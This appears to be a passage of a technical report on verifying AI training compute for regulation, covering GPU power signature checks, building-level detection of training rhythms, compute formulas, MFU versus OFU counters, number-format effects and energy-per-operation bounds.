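The signature check depends on inspectors having recorded every kind of work the operator declared. Kimpson tested a case where the operator had declared idle time, prefill and decode, but the isolation forest and threshold were based on decode alone. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle, and every prefill window was above the threshold. The operator had run only declared work, so the monitor was useless until someone recorded idle time and prefill too.

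This mistake is easy to notice. A more dangerous one is to leave a workload out of the data used to fit the isolation forest but include it in the recordings used to set the threshold. When Kimpson did this with idle, the idle windows scored so high that the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then raised no alarms on honest work, but it flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training. A verifier can detect this problem by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor flags it.

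The recordings also have to cover several days. In a separate check, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of a decode run. The monitor then flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days, even though the software was doing the same kind of work. With a reference built from several sessions, the monitor flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows over five days, each the first window of a run.

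One isolation forest can cover several kinds of work, since the complete version accepted decode, prefill and idle together, but all three came from a single small model. A company that serves dozens of models of different sizes would need many more recordings, and each addition widens the range of signals that the monitor accepts as normal. The margin was already thin, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and training and non-AI work mostly between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson did not test how the method performs as the declaration grows.

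### Classifier or signature check

| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to learn from | Training, inference and non-AI work | Every kind of declared work, but no training |
| Where the examples come from | Usually the verifier's own chips | The operator's chip, during an inspection |
| Use on other chips | Has to transfer to each chip it monitors | Avoids the problem if the verifier makes new recordings on each chip |
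| A new honest workload | May pass, or may look like training | Causes alarms until the verifier records it |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work resembles training | The work differs from the declaration |

Neither study tested a second GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp hope their classifier will transfer to other GPUs, since Rahman and Tajdari's NVML classifier worked on several data-centre chips. The signature check does not need to transfer if inspectors can visit every machine. If there are thousands of GPUs, inspectors would probably want to reuse recordings from a few of them, and would then need to know how much the current varies between chips of the same model.

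A direct comparison on the same recordings shows little difference in accuracy. Kimpson also fitted a classifier to examples of both declared work and training from his own data. It flagged 1.5% of decode windows, compared to 0.6% for the signature check, a difference of only three windows. The classifier had the advantage of learning on the GPU it monitored, which would not usually be possible.

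The designs differ more in how they handle unfamiliar honest work. The signature check is predictable, because the forgotten prefill caused an alarm every time. A classifier's response depends on the examples it learned from. Gargiulo and Kulp's second version of their classifier also learned from disguised training. When Kimpson rebuilt it and applied it to his recordings, it flagged 100% of honest prefill as training, compared with 2.4% for the version without disguises. A verifier who had tested only one version could not have predicted the other's result.

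The signature check therefore seems better suited to a data centre that has agreed to run a short list of inference services. An alarm there is a reason to investigate even if the GPU turns out to be running a physics simulation, because the operator did not declare that workload. For a cloud provider whose customers change their programs daily, the check would raise alarms much of the time, so a classifier makes more sense.

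### From one GPU to a building

Monitoring every GPU in a large data centre would take tens of thousands of probes, so verifiers would find it easier to install one meter where electricity enters a rack or a building. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Kimpson has since reported false-alarm rates for detection from a single GPU's current. For whole buildings, the only rates so far come from a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

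A building's meter can't record most of the detail that a probe on the cable picks up. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how researchers model the electricity demand of data centres, explains that a GPU can change its power within microseconds but its power supply responds much more slowly, and that changes at the level of the facility take at least about 50 milliseconds. This slower response removes the frequencies of hundreds or thousands of hertz that help to classify a single GPU's workload.

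The slow rhythm of whole training steps remains, and grows stronger as more GPUs take part. In a large run, all the GPUs calculate together and then wait while they exchange gradients. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the power grid, describes how the resulting jumps in power spread from the racks to the substation and the grid connection. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts, because one GPU has no others to wait for.

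Fluctuations in the power drawn by independent inference servers partly cancel out. If 100 servers each fluctuate at random by 1 kilowatt, their total fluctuates by only about 10 kilowatts, because some go up while others go down. The total would swing by 100 kilowatts if the servers were training a model in step.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every step waits for the slowest GPU, and overheating or a congested network can slow a GPU for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues simulated runs with 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second to test how drift affects detection. A detector that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 hertz.

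They therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a changing frequency:

1. The software cuts a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strong the signal is at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It divides each value by the median for the frame and takes the logarithm, which gives the contrast L.
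3. It searches for the best path through the frames, with one frequency per frame. The path earns L for each frame and loses one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency.
4. It divides the total by 36 and reports training if the result is above a threshold.

A path that has a contrast of 2 in every frame and moves 12 steps in total scores (36 × 2 − 12) / 36, or 1.67. The threshold was about 0.91, chosen so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it. These recordings contained inference and a few small training and fine-tuning jobs, so such workloads alone should rarely set off the detector.

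At this false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% at the largest drift tested. A second procedure, which combines the five-minute results over a day, raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

The meter does not have to be fast, but it needs to take at least two readings per second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers a full cycle of a one-hertz rhythm, so the high and low phases cancel and detection falls to 32%. Meters that record 15-minute averages for billing would not show the rhythm at all.

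### Honest work with a similar rhythm

The tracker detects a rhythm that workloads other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model, including a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive in regular waves, and a power controller that switches back and forth. Each of three classifiers that used more features than the tracker alone labelled each load as training in at least 97% of recordings.

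The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to buildings whose honest work resembles the simulated inference. Bulk processing of stored documents might not resemble it, because it can repeat the same forward pass at regular intervals. A verifier would have to record each building's honest work and set the threshold from that record, much as in the signature check. If the operator is also allowed to run small training jobs, the tracker cannot determine whether a detected run exceeds a legal limit. That would require an estimate of the run's energy use.

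Electrical equipment also produces oscillations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports a 14.7 hertz oscillation that lasted about two hours in an area with many data centres. This frequency is far above the band the tracker searches. But a meter that took two instantaneous readings per second, without first filtering out fast changes, would record it as a false oscillation of 0.7 hertz, in the middle of the band.

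### The lack of measurements from real buildings

Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from earlier research on the grid, which drew on published measurements. In that model, power falls by about 30% while GPUs exchange data. They designed the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. The detection rates therefore suggest that the method can work in principle, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would be right in a particular building.

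Other researchers face the same lack of data. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) measures training, fine-tuning and inference on H100s ten times per second, but uses a model to scale the measurements up to a whole facility. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) uses typical patterns for large training runs because real data is missing. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* concludes that nobody can confirm the signatures of real facilities without data that facility owners keep private.

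*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply, uses a recording of a commercial rack whose power drops by 80% within milliseconds when the GPUs communicate. This drop is much deeper than the one in the simulation and would make training easier to detect.

But *EasyRider* describes a power supply designed to remove such swings, because they can destabilise the grid. It stores energy and spreads each change over 30 seconds or more, so a one-second training step would leave almost no trace at a meter outside the rack.

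Grid companies are starting to require this kind of smoothing. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the US utility Southern Company limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, a range that includes the whole band the tracker searches. A 200-megawatt training run whose power falls by 30% in every step swings by 60 megawatts, so its owner would probably have to smooth it even if they weren't trying to hide the training.

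The verifier could respond by placing the meter between the energy storage and the GPUs, where the swings are still visible. Kimpson and colleagues note that a meter on the storage would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the storage is inside each rack, however, the verifier needs a meter in every rack and loses much of the convenience of measuring a whole building at once.

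## Counting operations from chip-hours and utilisation

Classifiers and signature checks can show that chips were training, but a rule with a threshold of 10^25 operations also requires a count of operations. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to estimate this number. A developer can multiply the time its chips ran by the rate at which they performed operations, or it can calculate the number from the model's size and the amount of training data.

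### Chips, time and speed

The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip, and U the average utilisation, or the share of the peak rate the chips achieve. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, they could perform 7.7 × 10^25 operations. At 25% utilisation, they perform 1.9 × 10^25.

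Billing records show N and L, and the manufacturer publishes H. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. Utilisation is harder to find because it depends on the model, the software and the network between the chips. In the annex, the Commission assumes 50%. One of its examples is an image model whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip, this gives 1.08 × 10^23 operations, just above the threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. If the true utilisation was 25%, training took half as many operations and the model falls below the threshold.

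*Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) compares large training studies in which the chips reached between 22% and 55% of their peak rate. The paper's own software reached 49% on 4,096 A100s but only 23% on 6,144 H100s. A guess at a run's utilisation can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

Without a utilisation figure, the formula still gives an upper limit, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. The Frontier Model Forum accepts chip-days multiplied by the peak rate as a first estimate, to find out which models need a closer count. An H100 running at its peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 117,000 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. A developer that trained a model on 1,000 H100s for 90 days used 90,000 chip-days, so it doesn't need a closer count. The developer with 10,000 H100s does, because its upper limit of 7.7 × 10^25 operations is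 far above the threshold.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The annex calls the other method architecture-based. For a large dense transformer, the usual design of a language model in which every parameter works on every token, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of 2 operations in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass.

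If the 10,000 H100s train a model with 200 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 200 billion × 16 trillion, or 1.9 × 10^25 operations. This matches the hardware-based estimate at 25% utilisation.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In the Commission's example, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. If the developer counted each token only once, its estimate would be 164 times too low.

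A developer can use this formula before training begins, which matters in the EU, where developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. But an outside verifier can use it only if they know the size of the model and its dataset, which many developers keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation partly because it reveals less about how a company trains its models. The hardware-based method also works for unusual training methods that no simple formula covers, as long as the developer controls the chips.

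### Models and texts that do not fit the formula

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula works only if P is the number of parameters active for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, setting P to 600 billion would make the estimate 15 times too high. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models. Erben and colleagues extend it to mixture-of-experts models by counting only active parameters.

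The formula also leaves out attention, which compares each token to the earlier ones. In a standard layer of width d, the matrices hold 12d² parameters, so they take 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. If the text has n tokens, each token has on average n/2 earlier tokens. Attention takes about 4d operations for each pair of tokens, or 2nd per token. The missing share is therefore

2nd / 24d² = n / 12d

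The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, both for attention and for the rest of the model, so attention's share is the same over a whole training step. For a model with a width of 8,192, attention adds about 8% to the operation count when each text has 8,000 tokens. With 131,000 tokens it adds about 133%, so the 6 in the formula should be 14.

This has had little effect so far, because developers have done most of their training on shorter texts. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and did only about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Erben and colleagues recommend the detailed calculation if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

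The Commission's test for when attention is negligible seems to contain a mistake. A footnote in the annex allows the simple formula if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. The calculation above instead requires the model's width to be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens, and the width is far smaller than the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would pass the test as written even with texts of 100 million tokens, where attention would take almost all the compute.

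### The 30% margin

Providers can use any method that, in their best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example when training is still under way. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk.

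The Frontier Model Forum lets developers leave out small items, such as the operations that normalise data between layers, if the omissions together change the total by less than 5%. It sets no limit on the error of the whole estimate.

The 30% accuracy rule is hard to meet for some models. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models for which both methods were possible, and the results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. In earlier work, they differed by up to a factor of two. If one method gives 7 × 10^24 operations for a model and the other gives 1.4 × 10^25, they cannot both be within 30% of the true value.

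For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower number. Here it is 9.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, whereas the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, above it. They also want regulators to compare the two estimates to catch false reports. But their example of an implausible difference is more than tenfold, so a company could understate its compute several times over and still pass.

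### Model FLOPs utilisation

The comparison is a useful check only if the two estimates are independent, which depends on where the utilisation figure comes from. Developers usually report model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. For a dense model,

MFU = (6 × P × tokens per second) / (N × H)

The cluster of 10,000 H100s has a peak of 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If it processes 2.06 million tokens per second, training the 200-billion-parameter model takes 2.47 × 10^18 operations per second, so MFU is 25%.

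MFU is calculated from the same formula, 6 × P × D, that a regulator might use it to check. If the regulator multiplies the chip-hours by the peak rate and this MFU, N and H cancel and the result is again 6 × P × D. The two estimates therefore agree even if the developer entered the wrong number of parameters. An independent check requires a utilisation figure measured on the chips themselves.

The "GPU utilisation" that NVML reports is unsuitable for this calculation because it can be close to 100% in a job with an MFU of 25%. In its annex, the Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it, so a provider that used the NVML reading could overstate its compute fourfold.

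Multiplying billed hours by a reported MFU can also overcount operations. Training software often calculates MFU only for time spent in the training loop, while billed hours include start-up, repairs and restarts. If a cluster trained at 25% MFU for 80 of the 90 days and stood idle for the rest, its average over the whole rental is 22%.

### Deriving utilisation from two counters

Pedersen and colleagues propose an alternative, overall FLOP utilisation (OFU), that needs no information about the model. It combines Tensor Core activity with the chip's clock speed, both of which DCGM already provides.

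Tensor Core activity, A, is the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are working. They perform a fixed number of operations in each full working cycle, so A is roughly the number of operations per cycle divided by the maximum per cycle. But the published peak rate also assumes that the clock runs at its maximum speed. When a chip slows down to limit its power or temperature, it completes fewer cycles per second. Multiplying by the clock ratio corrects for this:

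OFU = A × f / f_max

Here f is the actual clock speed and f_max the maximum. If the Tensor Cores work in 50% of cycles and the clock runs at 1,464 megahertz out of a possible 1,830, OFU is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

A monitor can calculate OFU for any program on an NVIDIA GPU, including inference, so a verifier still needs a classifier to tell which operations were for training. Other manufacturers' chips would need equivalent counters and their own tests.

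An NVIDIA research group training a model for robots on 256 H100s noticed that OFU was lower than expected. The engineers found a debugging option still switched on, which kept the Tensor Cores waiting. After they removed it, OFU rose 2.5-fold. The number of chips did not change, so an estimate from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation would have missed the difference.

### Padding, clock speed, peak rate and other arithmetic

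OFU is usually a little higher than MFU because of padding. The software divides the result of each matrix multiplication into tiles of a fixed size and fills incomplete tiles at the edges with zeros, which the Tensor Cores also multiply. For example, a 4,100 × 4,100 result with 256 × 128 tiles needs 17 × 33 tiles. These cover 4,352 × 4,224 numbers, so the chip performs about 9% more operations than the multiplication requires.

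Pedersen and colleagues measured the overhead from padding on H100 and GB200 chips, using square matrices of many sizes. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows, padding added 2% to 3% on average if the size was a multiple of 128 and about 5% if it wasn't, with a maximum of about 12%. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, it could add more than 50%, but large models rarely use matrices that small.

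They then ran 500 random multiplications in each of seven combinations of chip and number format, for five minutes each. The average gap between OFU and the true utilisation ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Correcting for padding reduced the average gap to between 0.06 and 1.2 points. However, the correction needs an exact count of operations from Nsight Compute, which is slow, so a monitor for unknown programs can only use the uncorrected figure.

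Clock readings introduce random errors, because DCGM averages Tensor Core activity over time but reads the clock speed at a single moment. During one long multiplication on an H100, the clock varied between 1,201 and 1,558 megahertz around a mean of 1,352, so a single reading could be up to 11% too low or 15% too high. These errors mostly cancel out over many readings. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, the average OFU from readings every 30 seconds was within about 0.2 percentage points of the value from readings every second. A training run that lasts for weeks has far more readings, so these errors hardly affect its total.

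The choice of peak rate can cause a larger error that does not average out. Most of the H100 can run at 1,980 megahertz, but in 16-bit arithmetic its Tensor Cores reach only 1,830. With 132 multiprocessors and 4,096 operations per cycle in each, the peak rate is

132 × 4,096 × 1,830 million = 989 trillion FLOP/s

Calculating OFU with 1,980 instead of 1,830 makes it 8% too low, and multiplying the result by 989 trillion gives a total that is also 8% too low. A verifier can avoid this error by working from the raw readings. f_max cancels when OFU is multiplied by the peak rate, so the number of operations per second is A × f × 132 × 4,096.

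Finally, OFU doesn't count operations on the CUDA cores. This hardly matters in honest training. Matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a transformer layer, according to an estimate cited by Pedersen and colleagues, and the usual formulas for MFU also ignore the rest. A developer could hide matrix multiplications from OFU by running them on the CUDA cores, but these are much slower, so the training would take far longer.

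### The test on 608 training jobs

A multiplication repeated for five minutes is much simpler than a training run, so Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with software-reported MFU for 608 real jobs, which an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users, used 8 to 5,888 GPUs each, and all ran on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's own training software.

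Average MFU and OFU were almost identical, at 25.1% and 25.0%, but the two measures agreed much less for individual jobs. The mean absolute error was 6.2 percentage points, and the measures differed by more than 10 points for about a fifth of the jobs. The correlation was r = 0.53, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

Pedersen and colleagues examined the jobs with the largest gaps and found two faults in how the software counted operations. Removing the 82 affected jobs raised the correlation to 0.78. They had good reason to remove them, but 0.78 describes how well OFU matches MFU after someone has found and excluded the faulty reports. For a regulator who receives only the reports, the correlation would be closer to 0.53.

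The size of the job made a large difference. The table shows nine of the 13 sizes.

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Average MFU | Average gap between MFU and OFU, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 |
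| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 |

For the 158 jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the average gap was about 2.4 points, and no job size had an average gap above 4.1 points. This is encouraging for regulators, who care most about large runs. But many of the large jobs were probably repeated runs of the same few models, so the gap may be larger for other models. For example, the nine jobs with 5,888 GPUs all had an MFU of almost exactly 13.6%.

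Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently came from wrong software counts, not errors in OFU, but their evidence covers only the two faults they investigated. After they removed the 82 jobs, the two measures still differed by more than 10 points in a sixth of the remaining jobs. For example, they do not explain the 12-point gap in jobs with 16 GPUs, which could come from either measure.

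### The job that reported 54%

The 288-GPU job from the start of this report, which had a software-reported MFU of 54% and an OFU of 26%, was one of the 82. It trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which saved computation by compressing its data from a width of 2,048 to 512 before passing it to the experts. Megatron-LM counted operations as if the experts worked at the full width, which inflated the total about threefold.

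When the engineers corrected the formula, MFU fell to 18%. The counter's figure was much closer to this than the software's had been, but it was still 39% higher than the corrected figure, so a regulator who replaced the software's figure with the counter's would have overstated the model operations by that much. Padding may explain part of the gap, since the compressed matrices were small.

The other fault affected a model with 8 billion parameters that combined several kinds of layer. The software treated every layer as an ordinary transformer layer and reported an MFU of 25%, while OFU was 16%. After a correction, it reported about 18% for later runs of a similar model, which was within one point of OFU. Both faults made the software overcount operations, but a formula that missed some of a new design's layers would undercount them.

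A gap between the two measures can also reflect a difference in what they count. When NVIDIA trained an image and video generation model on 256 GB200s, the software reported an MFU of 26%, compared with an OFU of 34%. The software had left out recomputed activations, and including them raised MFU to 33%. The higher MFU is the better measure of how hard the chips are working, but the European Commission excludes recomputation, so the original 26% was the right figure for its threshold. A verifier who used OFU for that threshold would have to subtract the recomputation first.

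### Why the number format matters

OFU measures how busy the Tensor Cores are, regardless of whether they multiply 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Pedersen and colleagues see this as an advantage because they can compare the efficiency of different jobs without knowing the format. It is a problem for compute accounting because the Commission counts every operation equally at any precision, and the number of operations at a given OFU depends on the format. An H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in 16-bit arithmetic, which raises its peak rate from 989 to 1,978 trillion FLOP/s. The same OFU over the same chip-hours can therefore correspond to twice as many operations in FP8 as in 16-bit arithmetic.

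During an NVIDIA training run that used 6,144 GB200s and a mixture of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit alone to look for faults. When they did, the number of operations per second stayed roughly constant, but OFU rose because maintaining that rate took more of the chips' capacity. Someone who read OFU as a measure of compute would have wrongly concluded that the model was training faster.

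To convert OFU into operations, a verifier needs to know how much of the work used each format. Pedersen and colleagues combine the peak rates with a weighted harmonic mean:

H_eff = ΣF / Σ(F / H)

F is the number of operations in each format and H is the peak rate for that format. If half of an H100's operations are 8-bit and half are 16-bit, the effective peak is 1 / (0.5/989 + 0.5/1,978), or 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. This is lower than the ordinary average of 1,484 because the 16-bit operations take twice as long. With this method, OFU and MFU on the GB200 run agreed to within one percentage point on average. The correlation was 0.98 across 174 jobs, each averaged over its whole length.

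The table applies the formula to the 10,000 H100s, which run for 90 days at an OFU of 25%. It ignores padding and recomputation.

| Share of operations in FP8 | Effective peak, trillion FLOP/s | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 989 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1,319 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 80% | 1,648 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| All | 1,978 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

NVIDIA's engineers knew the mix of number formats because they ran the software. An outside verifier would have to rely on the developer, who could halve the count by claiming that 8-bit work was 16-bit. Reading the program code would not be enough to check this claim, because NVIDIA's mathematical library selects how to carry out each multiplication and sometimes uses the 16-bit circuits for work in another format. A verifier could use Nsight Compute, which can count operations separately for each format, on short samples of the run.

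If nobody can separate the formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest one, which makes the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. For a developer that used only a little 8-bit arithmetic, the estimate could be nearly twice the true figure. A run of 6 × 10^24 operations could appear to be almost 1.2 × 10^25, which would put it above the EU threshold.

The format also affects the simple ceiling from chip-hours. The 10,000 H100s could have performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at their 8-bit peak, which is above California's threshold of 10^26, but they could not have reached the threshold at their 16-bit peak. A regulator who wants to rule out a large run from billing records alone therefore has to assume the fastest format the chips support.

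### The error in a full count

Suppose the verifier knows that the 10,000 H100s used only 16-bit arithmetic. The average error across the 608 jobs was 6.2 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the total when utilisation is 25%. With an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25. That is just within the Commission's 30% margin, but many jobs had larger errors. About a fifth had errors of more than 10 points, which would be more than 40% of the total.

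If the average for jobs with at least 768 GPUs is a better guide, the error is 2.4 points, or about a tenth of the total, and the range narrows to between 1.7 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. The largest job in the test had 5,888 GPUs, so applying this figure to 10,000 assumes that the agreement holds at a larger scale. The run would exceed the EU threshold in all of these cases. With a quarter as many chips, the central estimate would be 4.8 × 10^24, and even a 40% error would leave it below the threshold. OFU's precision matters most for runs close to the threshold, where it would also be worth establishing the number format and correcting for padding and recomputation.

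## Estimating operations from energy use

Unlike the counters behind OFU, an energy meter can sit outside the chip, on a power cable, a rack or a building. A chip must use some energy for every operation it performs. If every operation took the same known amount, a verifier could divide the meter reading by that amount to get the number of operations.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists energy monitoring as a way to spot data centres that use more energy than their reported activity would explain. Baker and colleagues describe estimating operations by multiplying a chip's power by the operations it performs per joule and adding up the results over time. They warn that operations per joule depend on the program, clock speed, temperature and wear on the chip. A verifier therefore needs a good estimate of that rate to convert an energy reading into a useful count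 of operations.

### Power, operations and overhead

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, model the power of a chip as

P = r × F + P₀

Here r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead power, which the chip draws even when it calculates nothing. Suppose an A100 performs 200 trillion operations per second at 1.5 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule) and has an overhead of 80 watts. The operations use 300 watts, so the chip draws 380 watts in total.

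A power meter measures only a chip's total power, which here is 380 watts. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second at 0.75 picojoules each uses 300 watts for those operations, so it gives this reading if its overhead is 80 watts. A chip with less overhead that performs slightly more operations per second can give the same reading. A more accurate meter doesn't help distinguish them, because their total power is identical.

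The formula for r does not include clock speed because a faster clock raises power and operations per second in the same proportion, which leaves the energy per operation unchanged. But chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage.

### Energy per operation on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation of matrix multiplication on one A100 in 60 conditions, combining five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of values. The matrices were always 2,048 × 2,048, so each multiplication took about 1.7 × 10^10 operations. In each condition, they repeated the multiplication for about 1.5 seconds and divided the energy used by the number of operations. The GPU was busy the whole time, so each result includes a share of the overhead.

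The lowest result was 0.786 picojoules per operation, for 8-bit integers that were all zero. The highest was 19.5 picojoules, 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers with values chosen to flip as many bits as possible. The table shows how much each condition changes the result when the others stay the same.

| Condition | Why it changes the energy | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers use more circuitry, and 32-bit work runs on the slower CUDA cores | 13.5 |
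| Values | Transistors use energy when bits change, so repetitive data takes less | 1.88 |
| Data location | Fetching data from main memory takes more energy than from the chip's cache | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

One kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, could therefore represent anywhere from 0.18 × 10^18 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations if the format is unknown. In FP16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, the energy per operation ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A verifier who knows that the GPU used FP16 can narrow the estimate to between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18 operations. The middle of this range could still be wrong by a third in either direction, slightly more than the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines. These figures assume the GPU was busy throughout. If it was idle for part of the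 time, it performed fewer operations.

Other experiments confirm that the input values affect power use. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that multiplying random 64-bit numbers on an A100 uses more power because they flip more bits. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), multiplying random values in that experiment drew 67% more power than multiplying fixed ones and ran about 4% slower. Each operation therefore took about 1.7 times as much energy. Another team found differences of nearly 40% on an A100 and repeated some of its tests on three other GPU models.

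The effect of data location is probably small only for large matrix multiplications. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in programs that mostly wait for memory, such as token-by-token generation, whose energy per operation could be well above the FP16 range in their test.

### Honest work on a calibrated chip

The conversion is much more accurate when the verifier knows what kind of program is running. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) measured the energy of optimised AI kernels on NVIDIA's B200. Estimates of a kernel's energy that assumed a fixed energy per operation were wrong by 5.9% on average and 25% at most. Estimates of operations with errors of that size would meet the Commission's 30% margin.

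This is a favourable case because the researchers calibrated their model on similar kernels and used input values from a known distribution. They note that the calibration has to match the workload's actual input values, and that each card needs its own calibration, even if the cards are the same model. A cloud provider could meet these conditions for a cooperative customer. An outside verifier would have to confirm that the operator's programs and data resemble those used in the calibration.

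Liu and colleagues reduced the average error to 0.7% with a more detailed model that accounts separately for calculation and the different routes data takes through the chip. In one multiplication, moving data took 17.9% of the energy, even though it didn't slow the calculation. But the detailed model needs the chip's own counts of calculations and data movements, so a verifier who chose an external meter to avoid on-chip counters would still have to rely on them.

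Large multiplications also tend to reach the GPU's power limit, which is about 1,000 watts on the B200. The chip then slows its clock to stay within the limit, so its power draw stays almost constant while the number of operations per second depends on how much energy each one takes. Liu and colleagues wrote a multiplication program that used 5.6% less energy than the best version in NVIDIA's library and ran 5.2% faster. Both programs would draw about 1,000 watts, so a verifier who converted energy to operations at the same rate for both would miss the difference in speed.

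### The largest amount a reading cannot exclude

The average error on honest work is little help in judging an operator who has a reason to mislead the verifier. For that case, Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest undeclared computation that a power trace cannot exclude, divided by the number of operations the machine could perform in the declared format over the same period. If β is 0.5, the operator could have done undeclared work equal to half the machine's capacity, though this is not evidence that they did.

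They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran in the declared format, here FP16. Two limits then apply to undeclared work, and β is the smaller of them:

energy limit = (h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ / F_max) / r_min

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

The energy limit depends on how much of the measured energy the verifier cannot assign to declared work or overhead. The terms have these values on the A100:

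- h is the share of the machine's FP16 capacity that the declared work uses.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules. The verifier does not know where in this range the declared work falls, so up to 1.09 picojoules per operation remains unexplained.
- ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead, 41.2 watts. Readings of an idle GPU ranged from 63 watts when it was cold to 96 watts just after heavy work, and the researchers widened this range by 5% at each end for meter error.
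- F_max is the peak rate in FP16, 312 trillion operations per second. Dividing ΔP₀ by F_max gives 0.13 picojoules.
- r_min is the least energy that one more operation could take, 0.51 picojoules.

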